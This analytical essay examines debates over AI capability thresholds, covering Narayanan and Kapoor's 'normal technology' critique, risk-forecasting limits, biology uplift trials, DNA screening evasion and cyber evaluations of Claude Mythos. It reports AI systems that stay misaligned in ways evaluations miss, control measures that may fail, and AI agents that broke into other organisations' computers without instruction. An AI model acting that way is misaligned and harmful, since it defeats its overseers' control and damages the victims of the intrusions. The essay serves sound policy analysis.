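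Narayanan and Kapoor have since made a partial concession about the tests. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. If evaluations often miss misalignment, passing them is weaker evidence that a system is safe, and a misaligned system could move up from minor tasks to major ones. Preventing harm would then depend mostly on the downstream defences.

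Those defences are probably weakest inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects these companies to be among the most important users of their own models, and it sees no particular obstacle to slow them down, since they are skilled at using AI and lightly regulated. An AI company can use its latest model for research almost at once, while a hospital may take years to trust a new system with anything serious. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns use inside AI companies, so the argument that adoption will be slow and careful is a weak objection to it. The AI Futures Project also notes that using AI for defence doesn't help if the defender's AI is misaligned too.

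None of this shows that the risk is above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude only that the case for a nonzero risk rests on assumptions that may be false, and that research could help check those assumptions for the kinds of systems people are building. Many people who worry about misalignment could agree.

### Numbers without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the approach of the two readers in the earlier calculation, who put a probability on those assumptions and carried on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

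Most risk estimates are inductive, based on records of similar events, which forecasters call a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these has much bearing on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

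A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a precise model of how something works, as a poker player does. Narayanan and Kapoor say that asteroids are the only existential risk for which this is even partly possible. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often larger, unobserved impacts happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable model for AI. People have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether anyone could control the result.

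That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while another quarter said 0.25% or less.

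Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose judgement to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1 question in 100, and the gap in their scores on those questions is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

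Those figures are much too high for a well-designed contest. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so most of the difference in scores is luck. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the luck largely cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If all the questions are long shots, with true chances spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand are enough, because the second forecaster expects ten of them to come true and on average only five do. So a contest can detect a habit of overstating small risks, at least at the 1% level. But if her forecasts never go below 1 in 10,000, detecting the habit takes about 100,000 long shots, which nobody is likely to collect, and skill at ordinary long shots might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is right for very small risks, though they overstate it.

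They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who join the AI safety and forecasting communities are often already worried, and one common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They examine the reasons for underestimation less carefully because, they say, the burden of proof falls on the people who are using high estimates to justify restricting what others may do.

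They still want governments to adopt policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One commenter under the essay asked how they could know that restrictions would do this if nobody can estimate the risk. It's a good question, because if AI catastrophe has no reference class, there is also none for how a restriction would change its odds.

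Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities complement tools such as scenario planning and let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, but they doubt that a good record on milestones makes a person's extinction forecasts much more reliable.

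Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against capability thresholds than against forecasts of extinction. They extend their doubts to catastrophes short of extinction, but when the threat is deliberate misuse, some of the steps leading to a catastrophe can be studied through past cases or experiments. Researchers can count past attempts at biological terrorism and measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work. Similar evidence is much harder to get for a superintelligent system, because nobody has built one.

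### What they object to in each threshold

The usual thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Applied to thresholds, the arguments in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute raise a different objection to each, so they don't support calling all three risks speculative, as critics of thresholds may do. It helps to match these objections to the earlier formula, in which *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *r* is the fraction of it that the safeguard removes.

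Only loss of control clearly fits their definition, because *p* may turn out to be zero. The relevant evidence is whether the kinds of models companies build pursue hidden aims, and whether monitoring and other controls catch them when they do. AI self-improvement is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. But they concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve it. Kapoor and colleagues, who plan to test for self-improvement regularly, object that most existing tests use tasks where success is easy to verify.

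They accept that bioweapons are a real danger, not a speculative one, but deny that they are an AI risk any more than an internet risk, since information about these weapons is already widely available online. They add that existing defences, such as controls on materials, which they favour, will also work against terrorists who use AI.

That last claim is only partly right. Suppose controls on materials stop 95% of competent attempts, and AI raises the number of attempts from 2 to 40. The controls stop the same share as before, but the expected number of attempts that get through rises from 0.1 to 2. Assessing this risk therefore requires evidence about how much a model adds to what people can already do, and whether existing defences can cope with more attackers or more capable ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete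 catastrophic risk, so both sides believe this danger is real.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers will use AI in cyberattacks but think defenders gain more from it. Defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them, and Google has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software. If developers train models to refuse to search for flaws, defenders lose that help while determined attackers train their own models. Refusals are also hard to limit to malicious users, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user works in marketing or is running a scam.

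In terms of the formula, they claim that *r* could be negative, meaning that the safeguard makes things worse. They say this holds only if the balance between attack and defence doesn't change. Testing the objection means finding out whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If attackers pulled clearly ahead, that condition would no longer hold and the objection would fail.

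Evidence that answers one of these complaints may not answer the others. If a model helped novices a great deal with laboratory work in a trial, that would weaken the claim that bioterrorism isn't an AI risk, but it wouldn't make misalignment any less speculative.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project objects that the distinction between speculative and other risks is incoherent, and that even if it were coherent, giving speculative risks the lowest priority would be a mistake.

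The AI Futures Project's case against the line starts with nuclear war, where forecasters also disagree sharply. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and in another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. There is a base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would stick to it if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear war on live television and launched the missiles. Someone who knew the future would put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and the same is true of AI catastrophe. In both cases an unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project grants that AI is the harder case, but calls the difference mostly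 one of degree.

The argument from an all-knowing god is weak. Such a god would also know how every coin will land, yet people can still distinguish a coin toss from a question they could look up. The point about degree is much stronger, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly conceded it. In their essay on probabilities, they describe AI's lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

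The asteroid comparison also has a weakness that the AI Futures Project doesn't press. YR4's path didn't depend on what anyone did, short of deflecting it. The danger from misalignment, like the danger of nuclear war, depends on decisions that people mostly haven't made yet. These include which systems companies build, what they let those systems do and how closely they watch them. Researchers might establish that today's models can't cause a catastrophe under today's controls, but they would have to reassess the risk from next year's models.

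The AI Futures Project then applies the definition to the erosion of social trust, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor do want people to worry about. Nobody has a precise model of AI's effect on trust, and AI might even improve it, so this risk looks speculative as well. Narayanan and Kapoor could consistently answer that they would use milder remedies for it, such as support for the free press, and that these need less justification than restricting who can have an AI model. But their objection would then rest on how restrictive the remedy is, and it would hardly matter whether the risk is speculative.

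The AI Futures Project uses COVID-19 to show why speculative risks shouldn't come last. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. One extrapolated from the rapid growth in cases. The other, the "base-raters", found the world hard to model and thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The base-raters were wrong. The AI Futures Project worries that people who are very uncertain about a danger end up acting as if they were certain of safety.

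The COVID-19 example alone doesn't prove much, and the AI Futures Project itself cites the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a false alarm. There had also been pandemics before COVID-19, so it was arguably never speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, though the AI Futures Project replies that many people treated it as speculative at the time. The example is more useful as a warning that people can hold a reasonable doubt until it is too late to act.

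The AI Futures Project adds that preparation can't wait until a danger is immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say when the world they describe might give way to another, but they compare that later period to electricity arriving after industrialisation, so the AI Futures Project guesses at a gap of 50 to 100 years. It argues that some basic steps would be worth taking now even with that much time, and cites antibiotic resistance and the American federal debt as problems that earlier generations could have reduced. This argument supports if-then commitments more strongly than it supports most AI policies, because a commitment postpones much of the expense until the capability arrives.

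### Does "might be zero" mean low priority?

The AI Futures Project inferred that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting speculative risks last, though it admits that they never explicitly say so. The inference is partly fair, since they hold that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality and mass surveillance become far more important than catastrophic ones. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in its own right, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

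Astronomers did much the same with YR4. The 2% chance might really have been zero, and they took that as a reason to keep measuring. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a threat is real, that it would cause $100 billion of damage, and that $1 billion spent in time would prevent it. The expected loss is $2 billion, so paying for prevention straight away is better than ignoring the threat. Now suppose a $10 million study would settle whether the threat is real. Doing the study first, and paying for prevention only if the threat is real, costs $30 million on average, far less than either alternative.

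Waiting for the study makes sense only if the answer arrives in time. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives too late, doing the study first costs slightly more than $1 billion on average, so acting immediately is slightly better. Someone who starts with a probability of 20% instead of 2% should wait only if the chance of the answer arriving too late is below about 4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers like these on AI, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. People who expect gradual progress can wait for evidence, while people who expect a runaway loop within a decade have to assume that the evidence may come late. If-then commitments were supposed to let people set aside their disagreement about timing, but that disagreement also leads them to disagree about how much warning there will be.

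Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want a way of measuring similar to the "if" half of a commitment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system that identifies when agents have crossed "capability thresholds" for transformative effects in various fields. They consider crossing such a threshold necessary but not always sufficient for those effects, and they don't attach safeguards to the thresholds.

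The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) responds similarly to a danger that, according to the institute, people in policy often consider close to science fiction. The institute thinks loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, and wants people to monitor indicators so they can intervene early. At level 5 on its scale, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

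If a risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, that is a reason to support a threshold that triggers more testing and disclosure. It also counts against a threshold that halts development or restricts access to a model, but only if testing can show whether the risk is real before the harm occurs.

### Where the two groups have got to

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer the AI Futures Project point by point. They wrote that the reply, which they attribute to Scott Alexander, "mostly talks past us", and that they preferred moderated conversations. The guide therefore does not directly answer the objections to their definition of speculative risk.

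In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini then brought them together and wrote the first draft of the statement that Asterisk published.

The statement doesn't use the word "speculative", but both groups endorse many precautions against misalignment. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They oppose letting current AI systems autonomously control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during training as well as at the end, and they agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous.

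Narayanan and Kapoor accept all of these measures against a risk that they think may be zero. The measures limit what AI systems may control or make companies disclose more, and none restricts who can obtain a model. This suggests that, for a loss-of-control threshold, both groups should be able to accept safeguards that keep a model away from critical systems or bring in outside auditors. Whether to ban open weights or stop development still depends on which group is right.

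The two sides still disagree about how long control can work without alignment. *AI 2027* expects other control mechanisms to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman, and so considers solving alignment extremely important for the most advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more trust in the other mechanisms. They returned to the subject in September 2026, after a series of incidents with agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They observe that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they offer their own view as a middle ground between that community and the cybersecurity community.

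## Weighing the evidence for biological weapons thresholds

The objection is easiest to test against data in the case of biological weapons, because researchers can give half of a group of novices an AI model and compare how many in each half succeed at laboratory tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorism is a real danger, so their objection here is about marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to that danger.

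### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The critics have their own method for this. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted it from computer security, and Narayanan is one of the co-authors. They wrote it for decisions about releasing a model's weights, so using it on a capability threshold is an extension, but a natural one. For the threshold of helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, the six steps look like this:

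1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the attacker, the attacker's resources and the method. The companies' thresholds do reasonably well here.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** The analyst works out how likely such a person is to try, and to succeed, with a search engine and no AI. The threshold wording has nothing on this.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** For biological weapons these include controls on materials and equipment, screening of DNA orders, police work and public health. A list isn't enough, because the analyst also has to judge how well each one works.
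4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. They also check whether the extra help would get an attacker past the existing defences.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.** If suppliers could cancel out the extra risk with slightly stricter checks, restricting the model is harder to justify.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include how fast models are improving and how well attackers would use them.

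Uplift studies get most of the attention, but they address only the fourth step.

Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One of the six was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether open-weight models could give many people access to pandemic agents. Kapoor and colleagues judged that it identified the threat clearly and covered the existing defences in part, but didn't adequately address the other four steps. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't show on its own that the risk has gone up.

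The method can also show that AI adds risk. The same paper reports considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual images of real people without consent. But the method covers only threats that somebody has already thought of, and it has no step for weighing a model's risks against its benefits, so a developer can't use it alone to decide where a threshold should go.

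According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### From written plans to a real laboratory

The first controlled studies involved no lab work. In early 2024 three RAND researchers, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported a study in which 36 people planned a biological attack with or without a language model. The plans were about equally good, although the models often refused to help. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that refused less. With the model, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

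These studies are now out of date because the models have improved so much. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result left open whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone got four hours of training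 in using language models beforehand.

The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

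Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. The table gives the full results, and its last column divides the success rate with models by the rate without. A figure above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
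| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Pipetting accurately | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But the trial did find some hints of a real benefit. The model group grew cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, though *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17.

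Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this because so few people had finished. Since they chose this analysis after seeing the data, it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered, but it's probably the best single guess at those models' effect on an individual task.

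The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This could raise suspicions of bias, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding would have made it hard to bias the outcome.

### How much uplift the trial leaves possible

A null result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a fairly large one, so this evidence doesn't rule out that AI helps novices make viruses.

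The upper end of the interval for the main outcome is a ratio of 2.62, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues also give an interval for the difference between the groups, which runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of the models. Adding 6.9 points to 6.6% gives 13.5%. The two answers differ because the 6.6% is itself uncertain, and the two calculations handle that differently. Mid-2025 models may have doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, or slightly more than doubled it, but they may also have cut it by three quarters. A fivefold or tenfold increase is very hard to reconcile with the data.

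The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. If three more people in the model group had finished, the headline result would have been 9.1% with models and 6.6% without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to reliably detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, based on the same kind of calculation they used to choose their sample size.

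The threshold in Karnofsky's primer is a better than 10% chance that a novice with a model produces and releases a catastrophic weapon. Four successes out of 77 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and five out of 76 with about 3% to 14%. On this evidence, the internet brought novices about as close to this threshold as the models did. Both groups were probably well below it, since completing three tasks in a well-stocked laboratory is much easier than making and releasing a weapon. But because the threshold specifies a total chance of success rather than an increase, a model could cross it by raising a novice's chance from 9% to 11%.

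The existing risk matters just as much as the uplift. Suppose the number of attempts stays the same and models multiply a novice's chance of causing a catastrophe by the full 2.62. If that chance was 1 in 100,000, the models add about 1.6 in 100,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that is an added expected loss of $16 million, and a safeguard that halves it saves $8 million. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the same uplift adds $1.6 billion and the safeguard saves $800 million. The $500 million safeguard from the earlier example would therefore cost more than it saves at the lower existing risk, but less than it saves at the higher one. The trial can't settle which existing risk is closer to the truth, because all its participants were trying to succeed and none intended harm.

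In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust that number, with some reason, because it is a personal judgement about a rare event. However, once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together. In the institute's 2022 tournament on human extinction, months of argument had changed few minds. People seem more willing to change their estimates when they have experimental results to look at.

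There are good reasons to think the trial understates what a determined attacker could do with AI. It lasted only eight weeks, and participants couldn't study between sessions. Many used the models badly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photo of their work to the model. The models were also from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

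Small gains could also build up over a longer project. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five independent steps, a novice would be nearly six times as likely to complete all five. The gains didn't build up in the trial, where the pooled estimate of the benefit for the three core tasks together was 1.32. But participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project.

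Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy anything or avoid attention, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. The success rates in both groups are therefore higher than a terrorist could expect. The effect on the ratio between the groups is unclear, because a model might help a lot with buying equipment or hardly at all.

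### Tests of stronger models

Most published tests of later models are done on computers or on paper, where uplift is much easier to find. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

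That interval starts just above where the interval for the laboratory trial ends. The comparison is loose, because one study measures accuracy and the other measures completion. Still, it's a good reason not to treat a model's score on biology questions as a measure of how dangerous the model is when someone uses it.

Anthropic has tested newer models with people who have more training. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, while the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. But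 Anthropic had set the bar for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 errors, and no one produced a protocol that would have worked.

The groups are too small to support fine distinctions. People using Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier round averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor, perhaps because they had an extra day. Nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledges a large gap between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

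Two months later Anthropic reported what it considered its strongest evidence yet about scientific expertise. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each working with an expert in language models, used Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

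Six teams are weak evidence for that conclusion. If all six were equally good and the ranking was pure luck, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so there is no way to check whether the specialists would have won without it. The graders' estimate that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days is more striking, but it is only an estimate. In a separate exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan turned out to have critical gaps. The teams said the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages where the critics expect attackers to fail.

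None of this directly tests a threshold about novices, but it may still be relevant to the danger, because a real attacker might well have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A developer that tested only complete beginners would miss this. In April, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed its novice threshold, but applied the safeguards anyway.

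The evidence still lacks an obvious experiment, a larger repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill, which would be more useful to both sides than another set of exam questions.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Many people who doubt the bioweapons threat argue that the real barriers to making a virus are tacit knowledge, equipment and materials, rather than information. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up by doing something and can't easily get from a page. If they are right, a model that answers every question perfectly still won't get a novice very far. Kapoor and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument in 2024, writing that access to information "might not be a major barrier" and that the stronger interventions might come later in the process.

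The laboratory trial appears to support this view, and Hong and colleagues suggest that hands-on demands may explain part of the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so watching someone do a procedure seems to help more than reading about it.

Before the trial, experts expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. More than 80% of both groups failed to assemble DNA, and much of the difficulty was in choosing the right fragments and supplies. The models should have been good at this, but they often gave wrong answers.

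Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that builds some of the tests Anthropic uses, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) conclude in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. They also found that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026.

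How long the null result stays useful depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot won't help them much, and the trial will remain reassuring for years. If they failed because the models recommended the wrong DNA, the trial mostly reflects faults that developers have since been fixing. Both explanations are probably partly true, and only another trial can show how much each contributed.

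Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. In eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only novices finished the core tasks, which is some evidence for this. It also supports the critics, because those novices did it without AI. If foundational skills are enough and people can learn them from YouTube, the danger is real, but a model may add little to it.

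Models could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers by controlling the equipment themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. The laboratory is simulated, so success would be only a first step toward showing that the model could do the same work in a real one.

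### Screening DNA orders or restricting models

Critics who see materials as the bottleneck would rely mainly on controlling access to them. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. Screening has a big advantage over restricting a model: it works even if the attacker uses a rival's model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. It also leaves the many biologists with legitimate questions free to ask them.

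But screening only covers orders placed with companies that screen, and a laboratory with its own benchtop synthesiser doesn't need to order. An attacker might also disguise a sequence. Anthropic uses a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that pass screening and still assemble into something that works. In April, Mythos Preview could produce designs that did one or the other, but not reliably both. In June, Mythos 5 produced working designs that got past at least one screening method for two of the ten targets. This is well short of the ten out of ten that Anthropic set as its lower level of concern, and Anthropic isn't confident that the scores reflect real-world success. The June result does suggest that the two defences aren't independent.

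An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose 20 competent attackers would get as far as ordering DNA with unrestricted models, but only 10 would with restricted ones. If nobody screens orders, the restriction prevents 10 attacks. If screening stops 90% of orders, two attackers get through without the restriction and one gets through with it, so the restriction prevents only one attack. In this example, good screening removes most of the case for restricting models, as the critics would expect.

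If an unrestricted model also helps attackers disguise their orders, so that screening stops only 80% of these attackers, four get through when models are unrestricted and still only one when they are restricted. The restriction then prevents three attacks instead of one, which restores some of the case for it. Defenders of a biological threshold would benefit from measuring this effect properly, since testing designs against screening software costs far less than running hundreds of novices through a laboratory.

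## Weighing the evidence for cyberattack and loss-of-control thresholds

Cyberattacks happen every day, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Anyone who calls these dangers hypothetical therefore has to account for real events as well as experiments. The two thresholds need separate answers because a cyberattack threshold is about what people could do with a model, while a loss-of-control threshold is about what a model might do against its developers' intentions.

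### What Mythos did in tests

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it didn't plan to release the model generally because of its skill at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

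An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to take control. In one experiment, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a remote machine overnight, and it had produced a complete exploit by morning. These engineers are the cyber equivalent of the novices in the biology trial, and their result looks much more worrying. But they worked at an AI company, and an anecdote can't replace a controlled comparison.

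Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

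A developer has an interest in making its model sound powerful, so independent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) carry more weight. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

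AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes is weak evidence, and the change from no successes to some is more informative.

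In both simulations, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. These conditions made the attacks easier, and AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. The security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Project Glasswing's public record after five months, though it considers AI tools very useful for finding bugs. These complaints are mostly about finding flaws, but Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). AISI's simulations support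 the claim that the model has this ability. But if Schneier is right about discovery, holding back one model does less good, because attackers can find the flaws with another.

### The comparison with older bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan counter, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention, that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. One such tool, the fuzzer, feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Attackers could download these tools as easily as anyone else, but the tools mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems and money to spend on testing them. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should be different if society absorbed that change without restricting the tools.

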